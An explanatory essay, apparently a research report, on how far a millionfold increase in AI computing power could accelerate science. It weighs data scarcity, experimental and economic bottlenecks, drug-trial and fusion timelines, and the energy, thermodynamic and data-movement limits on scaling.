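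AlphaFold needed so little because biologists had already collected the expensive data. It was trained on about 170,000 protein structures measured since the 1970s, often by growing crystals of a protein and studying how the crystals scatter X-rays. The US managers of the archive that holds these structures use a figure of about $100,000 per structure, so replacing the collection would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also used databases of billions of sequences to compare each protein with related ones from other species. These comparisons help because two distant parts of a chain that tend to mutate together probably touch.

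AlphaFold was also trained on synthetic data. An early version predicted shapes for about 350,000 proteins that nobody had measured, and DeepMind trained the final version on a mixture of the measured structures and the more confident predictions. Adding the predictions improved accuracy, but DeepMind needed the measured structures to train the early version.

AlphaFold may not have needed all 170,000 structures. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues built an open copy, OpenFold, and retrained it on smaller samples. With 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the training set, it was nearly as accurate as with the full set. A good model design can therefore reduce how much measurement a field needs. But Ahdritz and colleagues could find such a design only because they had reliable structures to test it on, and they still used the huge sequence databases.

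The results are weaker where measurements are scarcer. AlphaFold's successors also predict how a drug-like molecule fits into a protein. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested several of these systems on about 2,600 recently measured examples and found that accuracy fell sharply on examples unlike anything in the training data, which are the cases that interest drug designers most. Epoch AI expects that similar progress with other molecules will require databases covering many more of their shapes and properties.

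### One atmosphere

Weather forecasting shows a similar trade. DeepMind's AI model GraphCast can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, while a conventional one takes about an hour on a supercomputer. When DeepMind compared GraphCast with the European centre's best physics-based model in 2023, GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European centre put its own AI model into regular use in February 2025, and says the model uses about a thousandth of the energy of the physics-based one.

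The AI model GraphCast was trained on 39 years of global weather data, about 57,000 snapshots taken six hours apart. Satellites, balloons, ships and weather stations supplied the measurements, and a physics-based model filled in the gaps between them. GraphCast's accuracy therefore depends partly on the physics-based method it outperforms. It also needs new measurements to start each forecast.

A millionfold increase in computing power cannot produce another 39 years of observed weather. This shortage of data matters most for rare events. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all strong hurricanes and typhoons from an AI model's training data, then tested it on some of the strongest on record. It consistently forecast storms weaker than the real ones. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model did better because it could apply what it had learned from storms elsewhere.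 But no ocean's records contain an example of a storm stronger than any yet observed. Forecasters could add simulated storms to the training data, but the AI model's accuracy would then again depend on the accuracy of the physics in the simulations.

### Cells without an archive

Biologists would like to do for cells what AlphaFold did for proteins. A "virtual cell" would be an AI model that predicts how a cell responds when a drug reaches it or a gene stops working. Researchers could use it to test millions of treatments before choosing a few to try in the laboratory.

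Cell biology has no equivalent of the archive of protein structures. The usual measurement counts the RNA molecules in a single cell, which shows how active each gene is. It destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a treatment and have to compare groups of cells instead. The counts also leave out important information, such as where the proteins are and what they are doing. A protein usually has one main shape, but a cell's response to a treatment depends on its type, surroundings and history.

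Early results were disappointing. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025) tested how well seven AI models, five of which had first trained on data from large collections of cells, could predict changes in gene activity when researchers alter one or two genes. None of the models beat simple methods. For pairs of genes, the simplest method added together the effects of altering each gene separately. Some of the models had trained on data from tens of millions of cells, but those cells were mostly undisturbed, so their data gave little information about the effects of altering genes.

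Since then, laboratories have concentrated on measuring disturbed cells. In 2025 the biotechnology company Vevo, now called Tahoe Therapeutics, released data on 100 million cancer cells treated with more than 1,000 drugs. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used this and other collections to train a model called State, and reported that it beat simple methods on the largest datasets. The institute was testing its own model, but the result suggests that earlier models lacked the right data more than computing power. In January 2026 Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, announced an atlas of a billion cells with altered genes.

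Even a billion cells will cover only a small part of the possibilities. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which can form about 200 million pairs. Measuring 100 cells for each pair would take 20 billion cells, and that covers only one cell type under one set of conditions. A useful virtual cell will have to predict the results for nearly all of these combinations from the few that researchers have measured.

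## Which goals depend on experiments and building rather than on calculation?

To build an atlas of disturbed cells, laboratories have to grow the cells, and more computing power doesn't make cells grow faster. Many other goals also require physical work, such as running a drug trial, making an alloy or welding a reactor vessel. Faster computers shorten this work only if their results let people do less of it.

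### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can use them. If those parts take up a fraction *p* of the running time and become *s* times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

times faster. The same formula works for a research project. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three of which go into designing the molecule. If design becomes a million times faster, it takes 95 seconds instead of three years, but the other seven years remain. The project is only 1.43 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, everything except design would have to fit into one year.

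Moderna settled on a design for its COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Design took less than 1% of that time. Most of the rest went into making doses and testing them, including in a trial with about 30,000 volunteers.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project's steps are fixed, but in research they often change. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a computer that picked better candidates could avoid whole trials as well as shorten design time. The law therefore fits a single project with a set plan better than a field that can change its methods.

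### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of this argument. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential. In its simplest form, their formula for total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the output of task *i* and σ is the elasticity of substitution, now between tasks instead of between researchers and computers. When σ is below 1, even infinite output of every task but one would leave the total no higher than the output of the remaining task, which is the weak link.

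Suppose that tasks with a share *s* of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Total output then grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of the economy. The effect of making this work free and unlimited depends on σ, which measures how easily it can substitute for other work. At their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by only 19%. At 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

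The 19% is so low partly because the calculation assumes that the people and machines that used to do these tasks are left idle. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks and were equally useful there, output would rise by 78%. The real increase is probably between the two, since a programmer, for example, would need time to retrain as a nurse.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea to research itself. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its work between people and machines, and a number θ, which is below zero, measures how severe the bottlenecks are. If AI does a share γ of the tasks at no cost, and the laboratory spends its whole budget on the others, his formula implies that progress becomes

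(1 / (1 − γ))^((θ−1)/θ)

times as fast, compared with a laboratory in which people do everything. With the most severe bottlenecks, the exponent is 1 and the result matches Amdahl's law. With milder ones (θ = −1), the exponent is 2.

| Share of research tasks that AI does for free | Speed-up with the most severe bottlenecks | Speed-up with milder bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
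| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Once AI does a task almost for free, making it a million times better at that task adds very little. Raising the share of tasks it does from 90% to 99% adds at least another factor of ten. A millionfold increase in computing power would therefore help most if it let AI take over new kinds of work. The model also assumes that spending more money speeds up the remaining tasks, but a laboratory that buys more mice to study aging still has to wait for them to age.

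Forecasts differ on how long the weak links will last. Jones and Tonetti calculate that incomes in 2060 will be only 13% above their current trend if automation continues at its historical pace, but that growth will approach 10% a year by 2040 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that a one-time jump in output could be very large even if about 10% of tasks resisted automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

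Physical work is the most likely permanent bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people could remain necessary even with unlimited computing power, but only if there is some essential physical task that machines cannot do with any finite amount of computation. The model assumes that such a task exists, but it may not, because people lift, weld and pipette with brains that use 20 watts.

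### Why drugs became more expensive

Drug research has become less productive per dollar despite an enormous increase in computing power. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, as Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* recounts. That is a hundredfold fall over 60 years. They called it Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell notes that the tools of drug research improved about as fast as computer chips over the same period, and DNA sequencing even faster.

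Scannell and colleagues gave four main explanations. A new drug has to improve on the old ones, many of which are excellent and now cheap. Regulators became more cautious after each disaster and rarely relaxed their rules. Companies added staff and projects because they could afford to. Laboratories replaced tests on living animals with fast screens of molecules against a single protein, although they still understood the diseases poorly (summarised in Yao 2021, *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov*).

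Only the last of these is a criticism of how companies used technology. The first two would have made drugs more expensive however powerful the computers were, and without better tools the fall might have been steeper. But the record shows that cheap computation and fast screening are not enough to make drugs cheap.

In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley used decision theory to explain why screening more molecules had helped so little. Suppose each molecule gets a score in a laboratory test or simulation, and that the scores have a correlation *r* with how well the molecules work in patients. If both follow a bell curve, the molecule with the highest score is on average

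*r* × m(N)

standard deviations better than a typical one, where m(N) is the expected top score among N molecules. For a thousand molecules m is about 3.2, and for a billion it is about 6.1. Screening a million times as many molecules therefore less than doubles the quality of the winner. At a correlation of 0.4, a laboratory could achieve the same with the original thousand molecules by raising the correlation to 0.75. A faster computer helps much more if it makes the test more realistic than if it repeats a poor test more often.

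The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell and other researchers reported in 2020 that the number of drugs per billion dollars had begun to rise again. They credited better information about which proteins cause disease, much of it from human genetics, along with more flexible regulators and a shift towards rare diseases. Computers made the genetic studies possible, but the studies also needed DNA and medical records from hundreds of thousands of people.

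### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib is the best-known drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. One AI system picked TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, and another generated molecules to block it. Going from the target to a candidate ready for safety studies took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. This stage usually takes three to five years or more.

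The company then tested the drug on 78 healthy people and, in China, on 71 patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial in patients, known as Phase 2a, in which three groups took different doses and a fourth took a placebo, all for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

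This result is encouraging because lung capacity normally only declines in this disease. But each group had about 18 patients, the two groups' confidence intervals overlapped, and the trial was mainly meant to test safety. Human testing began in late 2021 and the results appeared in 2025, so the trials had already taken more than twice as long as designing the drug, and larger trials were still needed.

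Other programmes have had mixed results. BenevolentAI's eczema drug failed its second-phase trial in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of a benefit. In December 2025, Takeda announced that zasocitinib, its psoriasis drug found largely through physical simulation and machine learning, had succeeded in two final-phase trials. Biologists had already identified the drug's target, and another company's drug against the same protein was on the market, so computing contributed a better molecule.

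A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues suggests that AI helps most with finding molecules that are safe. AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, 80% to 90% of the time. About 40% passed the second phase, which looks for signs that the drug works. That is close to the usual rate, though the sample was tiny.

The difference matters because success rates multiply. From 2011 to 2020, according to the industry group BIO, drugs passed the three trial phases at rates of 52%, 29% and 58%, and regulators approved 91% of those submitted, so 7.9% of drugs that entered human trials reached patients. Raising the first rate to 85% would bring the overall rate to about 13%, while raising the second to 85% instead would bring it to about 23%. The larger gain requires knowing which proteins to target, which depends on understanding the disease rather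 than on designing a better molecule.

### Materials and fusion

Materials science should be easier to automate than medicine because it has no patients to protect. In 2023 DeepMind published predictions of about 380,000 stable crystals from an AI system called GNoME. At the same time, researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders and software interprets the results, had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days.

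Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The calculations had predicted crystals in which each element has its own fixed place, but in many real crystals similar elements swap places at random, and the software did not detect this in the X-ray measurements. The Berkeley team defended the laboratory's overall performance, and the journal later published a correction.

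The robots did mix and heat the powders without people. The problem was in interpreting the results, which better AI might well fix. At A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would need about 300 years to try to make GNoME's 380,000 crystals, but 300 laboratories could do it in about one year. Researchers would then have to test whether any of the crystals make a better battery, and whether that battery still works after several years of charging.

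In fusion, building takes far longer than calculation. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is meant to hold hot plasma in a magnetic field. In 2006, its members planned to produce the first plasma in 2016, but the current schedule has research operations starting in 2034. The delay was partly due to vacuum vessel sections that did not fit together and cracks in cooling pipes, problems that no plasma simulation would have prevented.

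Good design can still shorten construction. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is using stronger magnets to make a much smaller machine called SPARC, and calculations published in 2020 predicted that its plasma would release about 11 times the heating power put into it. Simulation can also help control a machine. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained an AI controller in a simulator, then used it to hold real plasma in a variety of shapes. But a power plant also needs walls that survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons, and no existing facility produces enough of these neutrons to test the materials properly. Physicists are building a facility in Spain to do so.

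### Decades of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts most of these limits but still expects extremely fast progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would hold it back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaotic or overly complex systems, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He predicts that it would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, including reliable treatments for nearly all infectious diseases and the elimination of most cancer.

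Amodei's argument depends on his estimate that about one major new technique a year, such as a better microscope or a way to edit genes, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers develop these techniques, often with little money and often years later than they could have. He takes this as evidence that ingenuity is scarce, and guesses that AI could find such techniques at least ten times as fast.

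CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, is his best example, but it also shows how building and testing limit the speedup. Biologists first noticed the odd repeating DNA behind it in 1987, turned it into an editing tool in 2012 and got the first treatment approved in 2023. If AI had identified the possibility at once, 25 of those 36 years might have been saved. The other 11 went into building and testing a treatment, so the process would have been 3.3 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have had to cut those 11 years to less than four.

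Amodei has an answer for this part too. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. With the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about

16 / *d*²

patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. An effect of 0.2 takes 400 patients per group, and an effect of 0.8 takes only 25. Better drugs would thus need much smaller trials, which are quicker to fill. But doctors would still have to wait to see whether a cancer returned within five years.

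Instead of waiting for a treatment's final outcome, researchers could measure something that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour. Amodei hopes for measurements of this kind for ageing, where waiting would take decades. But such measurements can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. When researchers later tested the drugs against placebo, patients on two of them died about 2.5 times as often as those on placebo.

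### An enzyme found in 21 hours

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery of the kind Amodei had in mind. Its biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, one of the genes sat beside short, repeating pieces of DNA and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR. Anthropic named it ART and said the search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

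Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years. He had not published the work, but he and his colleagues had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that his work influenced the result. It adds that Anthropic had acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed credit only for the pattern beside it.

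According to Anthropic, Claude independently found in less than a day something that specialists considered worth years of study. If Mestre's suspicion is correct, the episode is much weaker evidence of what AI can discover alone, but outsiders cannot determine whether it is correct without access to the training data.

ART is not a gene-editing tool under either account. People carried out all the laboratory experiments, and nobody has established what the system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who called the results interesting but preliminary and said they did not demonstrate gene editing. ART is roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, although biologists now have far better tools for finding out what ART does.

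### The case for a slower pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their 2025 paper of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a more capable model, innovation turns it into a product, and during diffusion people adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. A millionfold increase in computing power would mainly affect invention.

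Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Testing also takes time, especially when mistakes are dangerous. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but an independent check in 2021 found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model's test scores are a poor guide to how useful it will be.

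Amodei's best reply is that medicine is an exception, because doctors generally prescribe new drugs once regulators approve them. He is probably right about a pill that cures a disease. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case on goals that require people to replace buildings, power grids or ways of working. The two sides disagree more about whether AI would remove the obstacles than about what the obstacles are. Past technologies are an imperfect guide to this, because they could not suggest the changes needed to use them well, such as a better factory layout for steam engines, as AI might.

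### Better experiments, more experiments and robots

Optimists reply that abundant AI labour could help remove the bottlenecks. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's limits. Nobody can be confident of that, but some of the possible ways around the limits have more evidence behind them than others.

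More computing power could help most with choosing better experiments. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetics linked their target to the disease. Companies could have avoided many failures by following this evidence, and AI systems that had read every relevant paper might find more evidence like it.

Running more experiments at once also saves time, up to a point. Suppose an engineer wants to find the lowest of a million possible temperatures at which a reaction works. With one test per round, each result rules out half the remaining temperatures, so the search takes 20 rounds. With 1,000 tests per round, it takes two rounds. If a round lasts a month, running 1,000 tests at once saves a year and a half, but the search takes at least one month no matter how many tests are run at once.

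This is why Amodei can imagine 1,000 years of progress in ten years but doubts that anyone could achieve 100 years of it in one. Both would be a hundredfold acceleration, but the second leaves too little time for experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones. Some evidence suggests that AI can manage large numbers of experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside cells and cut the cost of one protein by 40%. These reactions take hours and a machine can measure the results, whereas studies of ageing in mice take years.

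More experiments require more laboratories, and robots could build and staff them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024 and 542,000 new ones that year. Most repeat a fixed movement in a factory and could not replace a laboratory technician. More flexible robots may soon gain the skills they lack through AI, since training in simulation already works well for walking and is improving for handling objects.

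Making the robots would still take time, even if their software were perfect. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year during one of the fastest industrial expansions in history. At that pace, robot production would grow a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in 20. Robots that built other robots might double faster, but the supply of mines, motors and electricity would have to grow just as fast.

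## Could a millionfold increase be built and powered?

At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts, roughly what New York State uses at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At today's efficiency, a million times as much AI computing power would need about 30,000 terawatts. That is more than 8,000 times the world's average electricity generation of about 3.5 terawatts, and about a sixth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels covering the whole planet, oceans included, could not supply it.

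Another power source, such as fusion, would not help, because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, 30,000 TW is 59 watts per square metre, while a doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre.

The starting figure is approximate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 GW for the hardware alone. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of an AI data centre's power to its chips, which would make the total about 25 GW. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) gives tens of gigawatts by mid-2026. These differences are small compared with a factor of 8,000.

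A single training run needs far less. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that an H100 draws about 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed, a run a million times larger than Grok 4's would use about 10²¹ joules, nearly twice the energy the world uses in a year from all sources. That is still impossible in practice, but more efficient chips could make it feasible.

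### What conventional chips have left

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient chips of the present kind could become. Most of a chip's energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them, so the energy for one operation is roughly

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Here Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches per operation, each of which charges one wire. C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre holds per volt), L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage. Because the voltage is squared, lowering it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy lost in the wires 49-fold. Much below 0.1 volts, a transistor passes almost as much current when off as when on, which causes errors in the circuit.

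Nobody knows how far engineers can improve any of these quantities, so Ho and colleagues gave each a wide range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for each operation on 4-bit numbers, and drew thousands of random combinations. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. They assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so chips could become about 207 times as efficient.

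| A million times … | Power at today's efficiency | Power with chips 207 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| The world's stock of AI chips | 30,000 TW | 145 TW |
| Grok 4's training run, spread over a year | 34 TW | 160 GW |
| The supercomputer El Capitan, which draws about 30 megawatts | 30 TW | 145 GW |

The last row assumes that machines for 64-bit numbers have the same room for improvement. The figures in the right-hand column are all slightly optimistic, because chips newer than the H100 have already achieved part of the 207-fold gain.

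The three readings of the forecast require very different amounts of power. A power supply of 160 GW would be enormous, but the US alone might have 100 GW of AI data centres by 2030 if current trends continue, according to Ostrovsky. A million times the whole stock would still need about 40 times the world's electricity. That estimate could be off by a factor of five either way, but even the low end is more than the world generates. Chips 1,000 times as efficient as the H100 would reduce the requirement to 30 TW, which is still more than eight times what the world generates.

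AI chips have been getting about 40% more efficient each year. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years.

### The Landauer limit

Chips of a different kind might do much better. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that the laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for erasing information. A memory made of a single gas molecule in a box illustrates the argument. The memory holds a 0 if the molecule is in the left half of the box and a 1 if it is in the right half.

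To erase the bit, a machine has to put the molecule in the left half wherever it started. It can do this by pushing a piston in from the right until the gas fills only half the box. At temperature T, one molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks to half gives

W = kT ln 2.

The molecule ends up with the same energy as before, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, the work is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A cleverer mechanism would not need less work, because erasure halves the number of states the memory can be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires disorder in the surroundings to rise by at least as much as it falls in the memory.

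Forethought used this to estimate the maximum number of arithmetic operations per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it loses at least 8 bits. To allow a little for intermediate steps, Forethought assumed 10 bit erasures per operation, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It estimated that today's chips manage about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve up to 3-millionfold. If everything in a data centre improved by that factor, a million times today's stock of computing power would need about 10 GW, a third of what AI already uses.

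No machine could get that close with ordinary circuits, for two reasons. The first is that random heat would often flip a bit held in place by so little energy. The chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier between 0 and 1, so a barrier of kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, makes that chance one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle, the chip performs about 5 × 10²⁶ switches a year. To avoid even one error in that time, it needs a barrier of about 61 kT, almost 90 times the Landauer limit.

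The count of 10 erasures is also very low. By the method of Ho and colleagues, an ordinary circuit would switch at least about 120 transistors for an operation on 8-bit numbers, losing energy at each one. Together, the two corrections multiply the 10 GW by about 1,000, to 10 TW, which is about three times the world's electricity use, not counting energy for the wires.

### Computing without erasing

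The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, so information is lost. A reversible gate keeps its inputs alongside the result, so a later step can undo the operation.

Keeping everything would soon fill the memory. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 how to avoid this. The computer records its intermediate results, copies the final answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to undo the record step by step instead of erasing it. This roughly doubles the number of steps and needs extra memory.

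The hardware must also recover the energy it puts into each wire. When a circuit charges a wire suddenly, it loses ½CV² as heat, where C is now the capacitance of the whole wire. If it raises the voltage gradually over a time *t*, much longer than the wire's charging time RC (resistance times capacitance), it loses only about (RC/*t*) × CV². Taking ten times as long therefore cuts the energy lost per operation to about a tenth.

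Running slowly is also the main drawback of reversible computing. A chip that runs at a tenth of the speed does a tenth of the work, so a data centre would need ten times as many chips for the same output. Using reversible computing to ease the energy shortage would therefore make the chip shortage worse.

Engineers have built small reversible circuits since the 1990s. In 2025 Vaire Computing, a start-up, tested a chip that recovered part of the energy used in simple circuits, but it was far simpler than a processor that could train an AI model. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to use them. Reversible chips may eventually matter a great deal, but nobody can yet predict when they will be available or what they will cost.

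### Sunlight on Earth and in orbit

The other way to close the gap is to generate more energy. Forethought estimated that AI's energy supply could grow by about five orders of magnitude on Earth. It assumed that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise 100-fold, from between 0.1% and 0.3% to between 10% and 30%. It also assumed that solar power could multiply the economy's energy supply by 3,000, which would bring the combined increase to 300,000-fold.

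The first step needs updating. At full capacity, AI's 30 GW is already nearly 1% of the world's electricity, so raising its share to 20% would be only about a 24-fold increase. Combined with the same 3,000-fold growth in solar power, that gives a total increase of about 70,000-fold, a quarter of Forethought's figure. The second step is extreme. The world uses about 20 TW of energy of all kinds, and 3,000 times that is a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

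Better chips would reduce the area needed. Solar panels in a sunny desert produce about 50 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. A million times today's computing stock would need 145 TW with the best conventional chips, so the panels would have to cover nearly 3 million square kilometres, about a third of the Sahara. This is physically possible, but it would mean building about 40 times the world's present electricity supply for computers alone.

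Forethought added another nine orders of magnitude for energy from space, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives. Capturing most of it would require collectors all around the Sun, and nobody has a serious plan to build them. Companies do plan to put data centres in Earth orbit, where some satellites can stay in almost continuous sunlight. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100. The same month, Google described Project Suncatcher, in which satellites carrying its AI chips would fly in close groups and exchange data by laser. Google said it would launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

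Heat alone does not make orbital data centres unworkable, though critics often say it would be the main problem. A satellite can only radiate heat, because it has no air or water to carry it away. A flat panel at 60°C radiates about 1.3 kilowatts per square metre, counting both sides, so a 1 GW data centre would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators. That is a lot of weight to launch, but the solar panels would be several times larger.

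Cost is a better objection. Moving to orbit saves on electricity, but electricity is a small part of the cost of computing on Earth, and the chips would cost at least as much in orbit as they do here. Google itself calculated that orbital data centres could not compete until launch prices fell below about $200 per kilogram, several times lower than today's. It expected this only in the mid-2030s. In February 2026 Altman, whose company competes with Musk's, called the idea ridiculous under present conditions, citing launch costs and the difficulty of repairing broken chips in orbit.

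The plans are also small compared with the forecast. If each of SpaceX's million planned satellites supplied 100 kilowatts, together they would supply 100 GW. That is about three times AI's power capacity at the end of 2025, but less than a thousandth of 145 TW.

### One run or many

Even with enough chips and electricity, a training run a million times larger might not be possible, because many of the steps in training have to happen in order. Each batch of text must be processed and the model's parameters updated before the next batch can start. Within a batch, the data must pass through the model's layers one after another. Extra chips can share the work inside each step, but exchanging their results takes time.

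Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how large a run could get before these delays stopped it. They assumed a model with 100 blocks of layers. Each block needs at least four steps per batch, and no step can take less than 9 millionths of a second, however many chips share it. A batch therefore takes at least

100 × 4 × 9 μs = 3.6 milliseconds.

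In three months, the model can process about 2.2 billion batches of 4 million tokens each, or 9 quadrillion tokens in total. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 440 trillion parameters. This training would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is the limit for a three-month run. A run a million times larger than Grok 4's would need more than 20 times as much.

Efficiency would start to fall much earlier, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (40 times Grok 4's training), because H100s would spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. Some of the delay is unavoidable, since light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock.

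Developers could raise this limit by training for longer. A longer run allows both a larger model and more text, so the limit grows with the square of the training time, and 14 months would allow 5 × 10³² FLOP. But Epoch AI doubts that developers will train any model for more than a year, because better methods would overtake it. If engineers cut the delays to a tenth, the limit would rise 100-fold. Larger batches would help most. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the largest useful batch grows slowly as training compute increases, but measurements by DeepSeek suggest that it grows about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. In that case, chips could work efficiently up to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered this rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek had trained many of its models on more text than was ideal for their size.

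Developers may also have to spread a run over several sites to get enough electricity, which adds further delay. Epoch AI considered US data centres connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Each model update would take at least 0.11 seconds, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. Even with batches of 60 million tokens, that limits the run to about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, an eighth of what the forecast needs.

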